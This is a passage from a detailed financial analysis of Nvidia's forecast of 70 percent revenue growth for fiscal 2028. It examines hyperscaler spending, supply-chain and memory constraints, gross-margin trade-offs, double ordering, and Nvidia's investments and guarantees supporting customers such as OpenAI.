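| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
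| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total leaves $60 billion to $80 billion for the fifth company, which Kress did not name but which is probably Oracle.

The $1.3 trillion estimate for 2027 has much less support. Kress did not say who made it, and at the end of October Fitzgerald described the companies' guidance for 2027 as early and qualitative. For comparison, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second quarter and 84 percent from a year earlier. That brought their spending since January to over $515 billion, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion in their budgets for the fourth quarter, about the same as they spent in the third.

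For the top five to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, the four would have to spend about $1.19 trillion, assuming they keep their present share. Starting from $215 billion in the last quarter of 2026, their spending would have to grow about 13 percent every quarter. That is slower than their average of more than 16 percent a quarter over the past year, but spending would have to start rising quickly again after a flat quarter.

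Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut is little evidence that Microsoft wants less computing. Investors may become a more serious restraint on spending. Amazon's shares fell when it reported results that month because its AI spending overshadowed the growth of its cloud business, according to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*.

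### Amazon's 2 million GPUs

The largest single order Kress described in August came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. She said AWS would add 2 million GPUs to those it already had, from the October quarter of 2026 through the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. Four of those eight quarters are in fiscal 2028, the forecast year, so at an even pace AWS would deploy about 1 million of the GPUs that year.

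The agreement also covers Vera processors, some built into Rubin systems and some sold separately. AWS will offer Nvidia's Nemotron models to its cloud customers, and Amazon will use Nvidia's robotics software and computers in its warehouses.

Kress gave no price for Amazon's GPUs, but her description of a planned data center in Ohio allows a rough estimate. She said it would have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.5 million GPUs, and that Vera Rubin would bring Nvidia about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. That works out to about $113,000 per GPU, including accompanying processors and networking. At that price, 1 million GPUs would bring in $113 billion in fiscal 2028, or between 27 and 36 percent of the hyperscale sales in the table for August's forecast. Amazon will probably pay less per GPU, because some early deliveries are likely to be the cheaper Blackwell generation and AWS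 designs much of its own networking.

It is unclear how much of the agreement binds Amazon. Kress said AWS "is deploying" the GPUs but mentioned no minimum purchase, deposit or cancellation terms. The long delivery period gives Amazon time to ask for changes, and Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium, as an alternative. The agreement is stronger evidence of demand than a budget, but weaker than a published contract with penalties would be.

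### The cloud backlog

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion in August and, as EconoTimes reported, $2.5 trillion in November. Huang cited the backlog as a reason hyperscalers were racing to install more equipment, since they can't collect the money until they provide the computing.

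None of this backlog is owed to Nvidia. The contracts run for years and cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the cloud companies will pay only part of the money to chip suppliers. Kress didn't say which companies the total covered. If it covers neoclouds, it could include the same computing twice, once when a lab signs with Microsoft and again when Microsoft signs with a neocloud to supply it.

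The contracts are concentrated among a few labs. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or some $280 billion. OpenAI also signed a contract with Oracle in 2025 that news reports valued at about $300 billion. If both commitments were still largely in place in August, OpenAI accounted for more than a quarter of the industry's $2 trillion in contracts.

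On the August call, Kress said that the labs were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", and gave this as the reason for Nvidia's financial help. It is also a reason to count the labs' part of the backlog at less than face value, because they may not be able to pay for everything they have contracted to buy.

### Do agents need 15 to 100 times the computing?

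Huang mainly attributed the growth in demand to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for a person at each one. He told the analysts that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human using the same AI, depending on the problem.

A chatbot usually gives one reply to a question. An agent plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code compiler, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model runs again at every step and has to take account of everything that came before. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). After 20 steps, the agent has produced 20 times as much text as a single exchange. If the model reprocessed the whole record at every step, it would handle 210 times as much. Systems that store earlier calculations avoid most of that repetition, so the actual amount of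 computation is somewhere between the two.

Evidence from outside Nvidia supports the lower end of Huang's range. In June 2025 Anthropic's engineers wrote that their agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations, and that systems of several agents used about 15 times as many. Anthropic sells tokens, so it isn't disinterested, and tokens are only a rough measure of computing. Agents have also taken on much longer tasks since then, which would raise the figures.

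Nvidia gave a larger estimate on its August 2025 call, saying that agentic AI needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as earlier models, according to Converge Digest. That estimate used older models as the baseline instead of human users, so the two ranges do not contradict each other, but they show how loosely Nvidia uses such multiples.

How much customers spend will also depend on the cost of each token and the number of tasks they give agents. Kress said that Vera Rubin reduces the cost per token by a factor of 35 compared with the most recent Blackwell systems. If that is right, a task that uses 15 times as many tokens as a simpler one would cost less than half as much on Vera Rubin as the simpler task did on Blackwell, and a task that uses 100 times as many would cost about three times as much. Nvidia's sales grow only if people give agents a great many tasks. Huang expects them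 to, and imagined Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees working with 400,000 or even 4 million agents that run all day.

Nvidia's accounts do not show how much of its sales are for training models and how much are for running them, as Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

### Customers' own chips, and AMD

Nvidia's biggest customers are also trying to rely on it less. Google has made its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), for more than a decade, and trains its Gemini models on it. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and the same month Amazon was running nearly 500,000 of its Trainium chips in a system built for Anthropic. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said OpenAI had just claimed that its own chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell, and asked why Nvidia was investing in labs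 that were designing competing products.

Huang replied that many custom chips only run finished models, in one cloud or for one service. Nvidia's equipment handles every stage from preparing data to running agents, and customers can use it in any cloud. That fairly describes many custom chips but not the TPU, which Google uses for training and rents to outside customers. Huang's argument works better for ACIE, where most customers lack the skills to design a chip and don't want to. OpenAI's comparison with Blackwell is also less worrying for fiscal 2028 than it sounds, because by then Nvidia will be selling mostly Vera Rubin.

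Customers who want to rely less on Nvidia can also buy GPUs from AMD, its main rival, without the cost of designing their own chips. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, beginning in the second half of 2026. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares.

While Nvidia cannot meet demand, TPUs and AMD chips mostly add to the computing customers can get. Once supply catches up, they could take sales from Nvidia. If Nvidia's share of the hyperscalers' $1.3 trillion in spending fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent, those customers would buy $260 billion of its equipment. With ACIE growing by 70 percent and edge computing flat, total revenue would rise 43 percent to $578 billion, almost exactly what analysts expected before the August call.

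### Whether AI revenue supports the spending

The labs' revenue is small beside these sums. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Those figures total $34 billion, but they understate what the labs earned by the end of 2026 because both were growing very fast.

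As a rough illustration, if frontier labs account for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028, they will be using about $172 billion of new equipment under the August forecast. Spread over a working life of five years, that equipment costs $34 billion a year, as much as the two companies' combined annualized revenue in early 2026. This figure covers only one year's purchases and excludes electricity, buildings, staff and the cloud companies' profit.

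Defenders of the spending point out that the labs could sell more if they had more computing power. On this view, revenue follows capacity, so it is a mistake to compare next year's chips with last year's revenue. Kress counted nearly 20 AI start-ups with annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. Dan Ives told Estrada that AI was earning money "quicker than expected". Hyperscalers can also recover some of the cost through better advertising and search, and those gains are not counted as AI revenue.

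Full use of the chips is compatible with the sceptics' case, because it shows that people want the computing at today's prices, which may not cover its cost. Much of the money also comes from investors. When a start-up spends venture capital on using an AI model, the lab that runs the model records revenue, the cloud company fulfils part of its backlog, and Nvidia sells more chips. If the funding stopped, all of them would suffer at about the same time.

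Huang went further than the evidence when he told the analysts he had heard that AI data centers now earned back their cost in less than a year. Nvidia's data center sales in fiscal 2026 came to nearly $200 billion. To recover that within a year, buyers would have had to earn at least that much from the equipment after running costs. That is several times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026. Some data centers may have earned back their cost that quickly, but the industry as a whole very probably did not.

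Nvidia can reach 70 percent growth even if much of the spending turns out to be unprofitable, provided that the hyperscalers don't cut their budgets and the labs and neoclouds can keep raising money until January 2028. Orders already placed should protect revenue most in the early part of the forecast year. The risk is greater in the final quarter, when Nvidia needs about $210 billion of revenue to meet the August forecast.

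## Why supply sets the limit, and what it costs

Nvidia depends on a long chain of suppliers, so a shortage of any essential part limits how many systems it can sell.

### From wafer to rack

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors by building up circuits on silicon wafers in more than a thousand steps. NVIDIA said in a November announcement about its suppliers that Vera Rubin uses two of TSMC's manufacturing processes, 5-nanometer and the newer 3-nanometer.

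Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. They stack a dozen memory chips and connect them through thousands of tiny metal-filled holes. Each Rubin GPU needs eight of these stacks.

TSMC then mounts processors and memory side by side on a layer of silicon that carries signals between them, and attaches the assembly to a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. TSMC calls this advanced packaging method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Amkor and SPIL also package chips for Nvidia. Foxconn and other contract manufacturers then put the packages on boards and the boards in racks. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors.

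Nvidia does not publish a timetable for each step, but typical times in the industry are roughly these:

| Step | Main companies | Typical time | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 3 to 4 months | Tight |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | About 6 months, alongside the wafers | Probably the shortest |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | 1 to 2 months | Tight |
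| Boards and racks | Foxconn and others | 1 to 2 months | Easiest to expand |

A rack therefore takes eight to ten months to make from scratch. Memory for a rack that ships in January 2028, the last month of the forecast, has to enter production by spring 2027. In August 2026 Nvidia still had more than six months to order that memory, provided a supplier had the capacity to make it.

On the August call, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the worst constraints. Huang didn't rank them, replying that "our entire supply chain is challenged" and that everybody was "running flat out", according to FactSet's transcript. The case for memory as the tightest constraint comes from Kress, who spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and named no other component. Memory also accounted for most of the new purchases Nvidia had promised its suppliers. This is good evidence, but it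 partly reflects price. Wafers could be just as scarce without their prices showing it, because TSMC tends to raise its prices slowly, while memory prices move with the market.

### Why new memory takes years

A memory maker that wants more output needs a building with filtered air, hundreds of specialized machines that have waiting lists, and months of adjustment before enough of the chips work. This usually takes two to three years.

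Memory makers also have reason to hesitate to expand. Their product is close to a commodity, and its price collapses when they all expand at once. Micron lost nearly $6 billion in its 2023 fiscal year after the previous boom. Long-term contracts with a rich customer make expansion less risky, and Nvidia has been signing them. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news agency Yonhap, attributed most of Nvidia's commitments to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

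Converting existing production lines to high-bandwidth memory is faster, but it reduces total memory output because high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Nvidia needs ordinary memory too. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can hold 54 terabytes of it for the Vera processors, compared with about 21 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory for the GPUs.

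The research firm Gartner forecast that prices in 2026 would rise 125 percent for DRAM memory chips and 243 percent for the flash chips that store data, according to CIO Dive. Expensive memory also hurt some of Nvidia's smaller businesses by slowing consumer PC sales in the July quarter, according to the company's finance commentary.

### What suppliers said about 2027

In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. Most of the benefit would come in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC can increase output mainly by getting more from its existing factories and by moving production lines from older processes to newer ones.

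The memory makers also planned to add capacity in 2027 and 2028. In December 2025, Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. It said that month that its first new factory in Idaho would produce wafers from the middle of 2027 and its second would open by the end of 2028. SK hynix planned to open its first factory at Yongin in February 2027, three months early, and Samsung expected to start a new line at Pyeongtaek in 2028.

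The factories will reach full output some time after these opening dates. Wafers that Micron starts in mid-2027 would reach customers inside finished racks in early 2028, when fiscal 2028 is over or nearly over. The companies made these plans before Nvidia's largest orders and may have expanded the plans since, but a factory that was still a plan in the summer of 2026 cannot supply much before February 2028. This timetable fits Kress's expectation that supply would remain a bottleneck "at least through the end of fiscal year 2028".

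Substrates follow the same pattern. Under an agreement Nvidia announced in November, the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus is due to add the extra capacity only in the third quarter of 2028, at least five months after the forecast year ends.

For fiscal 2028, Nvidia's contracts mostly affect who gets the available memory and have less effect on how much of it exists. Huang hoped extra output would come from small gains over many months, including better yields (the share of chips that work). When Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether supply would grow steadily or something would make more of it available, Huang talked about revenue per gigawatt instead.

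### The first Vera Rubin shipments

Vera Rubin adds another risk, because a new generation can have problems that Nvidia has already fixed in established products. In 2024, Nvidia had to change Blackwell's photomask, the template for printing the chip, because too few chips worked.

Nothing comparable had appeared by November 2026. Kress said in August that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20 percent of data center revenue in the October quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the actual figure at $20 billion. That was almost exactly the dollar amount her guidance implied, but it made up only 19 percent of data center revenue because Nvidia sold more of everything else. Racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to Nvidia's release, which TechPowerUp reprinted as *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings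 of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

One good quarter doesn't show that Nvidia can meet its forecast. The company needs about $210 billion of total revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2028, most of it presumably from Vera Rubin, so production would have to grow several times over in 15 months.

### From supply commitments to revenue

Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make from its suppliers, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. Nvidia said the rise was "primarily related to the procurement of memory". By 25 October the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

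The link between these commitments and the growth forecast is simple arithmetic. If C is the cost of the products and m is the gross margin, revenue is:

C ÷ (1 − m)

At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, each dollar of cost supports $3.64 of revenue. Sales of $700 billion, the top of the range that the August forecast implied, would therefore require products that cost Nvidia about $193 billion. The July commitments were nearly one and a half times that amount, but Nvidia doesn't take delivery of everything in one year. The finance commentary gives this schedule:

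| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |

Nvidia would have more supply for fiscal 2028 than the $87 billion of purchases it had committed to for that year, which looks far too small on its own. It had also committed to $92 billion of purchases in the second half of fiscal 2027, when its sales would use up only about $62 billion of products at cost. The remaining $30 billion or so would be available for fiscal 2028, along with the $32 billion of inventory Nvidia already held.

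Nvidia's inventory and its commitments through January 2028 totaled $211 billion. To meet the forecast, it would need about $254 billion, with $62 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027 and $193 billion for fiscal 2028 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). So it had covered about 83 percent of the cost a year and a half before the end of the forecast period. If it also wanted to finish fiscal 2028 with as much inventory as it held in July, that share would fall to about 70 percent.

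After sales for the rest of fiscal 2027, $149 billion of the $211 billion in supply would remain, enough for about $542 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028, or 34 percent growth. Any growth above that depended on orders Nvidia had yet to place or on talks with suppliers that had not yet become commitments. When Huang said that "at this moment, we have supply for 70%", he must have been counting some of this uncommitted supply.

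Nvidia's supply position looked stronger by October. At 75 percent growth, it would need about $241 billion of products between late October and January 2028. If the share of its $390 billion in commitments due by then were the same as in the July schedule, commitments alone would come to $250 billion. Nvidia probably added more for later years than this assumes, so the figure is likely to be lower. The Form 10-Q for the quarter, which might have settled the question, was late. Kress said on 1 December that it was nearly complete.

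All these calculations treat a dollar of commitments as a dollar's worth of finished systems, which is generous to Nvidia. A surplus of memory can't make up for missing wafers. Some of the money may also be for reserving capacity. The totals rise with prices too, so if memory prices double, an order for the same number of memory chips doubles in value. The jump from $119 billion to $279 billion therefore overstates the growth in what Nvidia will receive, and Kress did not say by how much.

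The finance commentary also leaves out cancellation terms. In past annual reports, Nvidia warned that it had placed non-cancellable orders for some components ahead of normal lead times, and had paid premiums and deposits to secure supply. It also warned that most of its sales were on purchase orders, which customers could cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. The largest customers may have accepted stricter terms since then, because their orders now run over several quarters. Unless most of them have, customers can cancel their orders more easily than Nvidia can cancel its own orders with suppliers.

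### The cost to gross margin

In November 2025 Kress said costs were rising but Nvidia was "working to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia held them there for three quarters. In August 2026 Kress told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year".

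| Period | August guidance | Reported or guided in November |
|---|---|---|
| July quarter 2026 | – | 75.0 percent (reported in August) |
| October quarter 2026 | 74 percent, plus or minus half a point | 74.8 percent (reported) |
| January quarter 2027 | 71 to 72 percent | 71 to 72 percent (guided) |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72 to 73 percent | – |

Huang said the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off" (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). Announcing the whole decline at once has an obvious appeal for a company raising its revenue forecast the same evening.

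The October quarter's margin turned out better than the warning. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* reported that analysts had expected 74.77 percent before the August call, and NVIDIA's 74.8 percent nearly matched that. But the guidance for January did not change, so the margin has to fall by about three points in one quarter. At the midpoints of the guidance, gross profit would rise from $87 billion to $93 billion in the January quarter. Because that quarter has an extra week, gross profit per week would not grow.

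For fiscal 2028, the extra sales are worth much more than the lost margin. Using the $403.5 billion that analysts expected for fiscal 2027 just after the August call:

| Fiscal 2028 | 44 percent growth, 75 percent margin | 70 percent growth, 72.5 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $581 billion | $686 billion |
| Cost of products | $145 billion | $189 billion |
| Gross profit | $436 billion | $497 billion |

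Revenue is 18 percent higher in the second column, and gross profit is about $61 billion, or 14 percent, higher. The 2.5 points of lost margin cost Nvidia $17 billion on sales of $686 billion. Its margin would have to fall below about 63.5 percent for gross profit to be lower than with slower growth and a 75 percent margin.

Kress argued that expensive memory differs from an ordinary rise in costs, because it is "a symptom of the same demand surge" that is increasing Nvidia's sales. This is only partly right, because Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs also use high-bandwidth memory, so rivals that take sales from Nvidia can also raise its costs. Memory makers take a larger share of what customers pay during a shortage, whoever causes it.

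### More systems or higher prices

Nvidia does not publish how many systems it sells, and Huang did not answer Rasgon's question about pricing. But the margin guidance gives a rough lower limit for the price increases planned for early fiscal 2028.

Suppose a system sells for $100. At the January quarter's margin of 71.5 percent, it costs Nvidia $28.50 to supply. For the margin to recover to 72.5 percent with no further rise in cost, the price must rise to about $103.60. Kress expected memory to become even more expensive, so the average price increase is probably more than 4 percent. This is only an estimate, because a change in the mix of products could also move the margin.

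The 15 percent price increase that Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial described before the August results is a reasonable upper figure. At that price and a margin of 72.5 percent, the cost of the same system could rise to 11 percent above its January level and 26 percent above its July level.

| Average price increase | Growth in volume needed for 70 percent | Share of revenue growth due to price |
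|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 63 percent | About a tenth |
| 15 percent | 48 percent | About a third |

Most of the forecast growth therefore comes from volume, even on the higher figure. But "volume" here includes customers' moves to more expensive equipment. A Vera Rubin rack contains more of Nvidia's technology than a Blackwell rack and sells for more, so the number of racks will grow more slowly than the table suggests. Vera processors sold separately also add to sales. Kress saw demand for about $20 billion of server processors and expected revenue from them to more than double in fiscal 2028.

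The November increase to 75 percent growth is harder to interpret because it could reflect higher prices or more supply. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. An average price about 3 percent higher than Nvidia had planned in August would raise growth from 70 to 75 percent without any additional GPUs. The rise in commitments makes more supply a plausible explanation too.

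### Whether supply is the only limit

In December Kress still said that demand exceeded supply, even after new export controls. Much of the evidence supports her. Suppliers are short of capacity, cloud providers report that Nvidia's chips are fully used, and Nvidia raised its forecast after securing more parts. Morningstar thought the 70 percent forecast would prove conservative if suppliers expanded faster than expected.

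Nvidia issued its guidance for the October quarter a third of the way through the quarter and still beat it by almost $8 billion. Production takes most of a year, so the parts for those extra sales must already have been in the supply chain. When Nvidia calls a forecast supply-constrained, it apparently counts only the supply it is sure of and keeps some in reserve.

The falling margin raises a doubt about the shortage, because a shortage exists only at a given price. Nvidia could restore its 75 percent margin in fiscal 2028 by charging 10 percent more than it plans to, since the cost of each system would then fall from 27.5 percent of the price to 25 percent. On $686 billion of sales, the increase would bring in another $69 billion. If customers really wanted nearly 20 percent more equipment than Nvidia could deliver, many of them should be willing to pay the higher price.

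Nvidia has good reasons not to raise prices steeply. It had probably agreed prices for some of the deliveries already. It also has to sell to the same few hyperscalers for years, and a steep increase would encourage them to invest more in their own chips. So the margin guidance doesn't show that demand is weaker than Huang claimed, though it does suggest that Nvidia expects some customers to push back on price, which a company with unlimited demand would have less reason to fear.

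Customers face other limits too. Some lack the electricity or finished building they need to use the equipment, and some AI labs cannot borrow enough without Nvidia's help. Demand that depends on a supplier's guarantee can still produce a sale, but it is different from demand from buyers who already have the money.

### Double ordering

When a product is scarce, customers learn to order more than they need. A buyer who wants 100 chips and expects to receive 85 percent of any order will order 118. Buyers may also place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras. A supplier that expands to meet all these orders then finds that some of the demand has disappeared.

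A fairly small amount of padding in customers' forecasts would explain the whole gap between their forecasts and Nvidia's. If customers' forecasts point to a doubling of revenue and Nvidia can supply growth of 70 percent, their forecasts exceed supply by 18 percent (2.00 ÷ 1.70). If customers had inflated their forecasts by that much, true demand would equal supply and there would be no shortage. Nvidia could still reach 70 percent growth in that case, but not if the padding were any greater.

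Duplication can also happen when no one is deliberately overstating demand. An AI lab that needs one large cluster may negotiate with two hyperscalers and a neocloud. If all three include the cluster in the needs they report to Nvidia, Nvidia hears about the same demand three times.

Nvidia has better protection against inflated orders than most chipmakers have had. It knows which customers have secured land, power and buildings, and Huang said in February 2024 that the company tried not to allocate chips to data centers that weren't ready for them. Installed chips are also fully used, which makes large-scale hoarding unlikely so far. But these checks work best for deliveries in the next few months. They are less useful for testing a customer's forecast of its demand in late 2027, which the customer can exaggerate at no cost.

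### If demand falls

Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss when it no longer expects to recover the cost of its inventory, and the loss can also cover parts it has promised to buy but not yet received. This loss is added to the cost of products and immediately reduces gross margin.

This has happened to Nvidia twice in recent years. In the July quarter of 2022, after demand for gaming GPUs collapsed, it took charges of about $1.3 billion and its gross margin fell to 43.5 percent. In the April quarter of 2025, US export controls stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The resulting $4.5 billion charge cut the quarter's gross margin by about 10 percentage points. Cisco, the networking company, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001, when its sales collapsed after the dot-com boom.

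The sums at stake are now far larger. A charge equal to a tenth of the October commitments would be $39 billion, which would lower gross margin by about 5 percentage points on a full year's sales at the November forecast. Nvidia could absorb that, since it would still earn close to $500 billion in gross profit. The more likely danger is that unsold stock, falling prices and lower sales all come in the same few quarters.

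Some of the parts would keep their value. Memory suits more than one product, so in a mild downturn Nvidia could use it more slowly or resell it. But a drop in AI spending would probably also lower memory prices, which AI demand had driven up, and Nvidia could then be paying 2026 prices for parts worth much less. The size of the loss would depend on whether Nvidia's contracts fix the price, which Kress did not say.

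Under the July schedule, much of this exposure falls after the forecast year. Nvidia had enough supply for 34 percent growth in fiscal 2028, so even the 44 percent that analysts expected would have used all of it. The $88 billion due in fiscal 2029 is riskier, because at a 72.5 percent margin Nvidia would need $320 billion of sales to use that supply. Nvidia had given no forecast for that year, and many of the new memory factories should be reaching full production then.

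## How Nvidia helps its customers pay

Some of the customers behind Nvidia's forecast want more equipment than they can pay for, and lenders won't finance it on those customers' credit alone. Nvidia helps them in several ways. Nvidia (2026) disclosed most of the amounts in the quarterly report it filed on the day of the forecast:

| Form of help | Amount | Who owes what |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in frontier AI labs | Nearly $50 billion invested | The labs owe nothing, and Nvidia gains or loses with the value of its shares |
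| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia pays part of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaults |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | Up to $3.5 billion | Nvidia pays the landlords if the neoclouds default |
| Minimum revenue for neoclouds | Up to $36 billion | Nvidia pays for capacity that the neoclouds can't rent to others |
| Data center leases for other companies | $20 billion | Nvidia owes the rent until another company takes over the lease |
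| Outside financing platforms | Over $500 billion planned | Borrowers owe outside investors |
| Longer payment terms | Part of $63.1 billion in unpaid bills | Some large buyers owe Nvidia for up to a year |

On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America added up Nvidia's commitments and guarantees and got about $500 billion. More than half of that was for parts and manufacturing capacity. The promises that mainly help customers came to about $190 billion: $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of minimum revenue, $20 billion of leases and $25 billion of further share purchases.

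### Shares in the labs

Nvidia's largest announced investments in AI labs are $30 billion in OpenAI, in February 2026, and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, in November 2025. Some of this money can return to Nvidia through spending on its chips. At the time of Nvidia's investment, for example, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud.

Only part of each dollar Nvidia invests comes back as sales. Suppose the labs spend 70 percent of the money on computing, which is the share of AI companies' venture funding that Kress said goes to it, and the cloud companies spend half of that on Nvidia equipment. A $50 billion investment would then produce $17.5 billion of sales, spread over several years. That is small compared with the $283 billion of extra revenue in the August forecast. The effect is larger if Nvidia's investment helps a lab raise money from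 other investors, because some of that money is also spent on Nvidia equipment.

Kress called the investments "a small fraction of our expected free cash flow over the same period", according to FactSet's transcript. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after a company pays for its own buildings and equipment. Nvidia's recent accounts don't support that description. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in companies of all kinds, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, while its free cash flow was $69.9 billion. Kress may have meant a longer period that includes future years.

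The shares also affect Nvidia's reported profit. Under US accounting rules, a rise in their value can count as profit even if Nvidia hasn't sold them, and such gains added $23.7 billion before tax in the same six months. So Nvidia's profit can rise when investors put a higher value on an AI lab, even if its chip sales don't. The effect almost disappeared in the October quarter, when Nvidia reported earnings of $2.70 a share, or $2.68 without such gains and a few other items.

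### The Ohio campus

In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of financing for the chips. The contract Nvidia signed in August was much smaller, capping the guarantees at $105 billion and covering the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

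SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, will build nine data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays defined portions of the rent and power bills. Each guarantee generally starts when the lease does, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions.

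The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes the contract as a "residual value guaranty" that also covers transmission costs. Such a contract usually protects an owner if an asset ends up worth less than expected. Nvidia may therefore be insuring part of the site's value as well as OpenAI's rent.

*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) presented the August deal as a retreat from as much as $250 billion in guarantees to less than $120 billion. The total fell mostly because the project was smaller. The guarantees worked out to $25 billion per gigawatt in the July plan and $24.7 billion in the August contract. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which at the same rate would add $94 billion and bring the total to about $199 billion. The important change is that Nvidia alone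 decides whether to use that option, so it can wait to see how OpenAI's finances develop.

Kress seems to have wanted more caution. When she became interim chief executive in November after Huang resigned, Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said she had pushed back as he took the company deeper into AI investments. The article put the final Ohio plan at $120 billion, above the cap in Nvidia's filing, so the figure may include other support. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence of who decided what, but a careful finance chief would probably ask for a cap, a gradual start and an early exit.

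The deal should pay Nvidia well if the campus fills up. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Kress gave for Vera Rubin, the first set of equipment would bring Nvidia $170 billion in revenue and, at a gross margin of 72.5 percent, $123 billion in gross profit, more than the whole guarantee. Kress also said the site could go through several upgrades in 20 years. But the guarantee covers only land, power and the building, so OpenAI or its backers must still finance the equipment.

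The Ohio guarantee is by far the largest of Nvidia's promises to support a customer, but Nvidia will receive little or none of this revenue in fiscal 2028, the year for which it forecasts 70 percent growth. It expects the first of the nine buildings to be ready in fiscal 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028.

By November, the maximum Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Ohio still accounted for up to $105 billion. The rest had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion, possibly because Nvidia was backing a second lab. Kress had said in August that Nvidia would support another frontier lab's credit for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing, and EconoTimes had reported that Nvidia was considering billions in credit backing for a data center that the neocloud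 Nscale planned for Anthropic.

Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, but most of them had not yet taken effect, so this is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Minimum revenue for neoclouds

In the July quarter, Nvidia introduced revenue guarantees, which take the place of the long rental contract that lenders usually want. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if nobody else does. In exchange, it gets a share of the neocloud's revenue above the guaranteed minimum.

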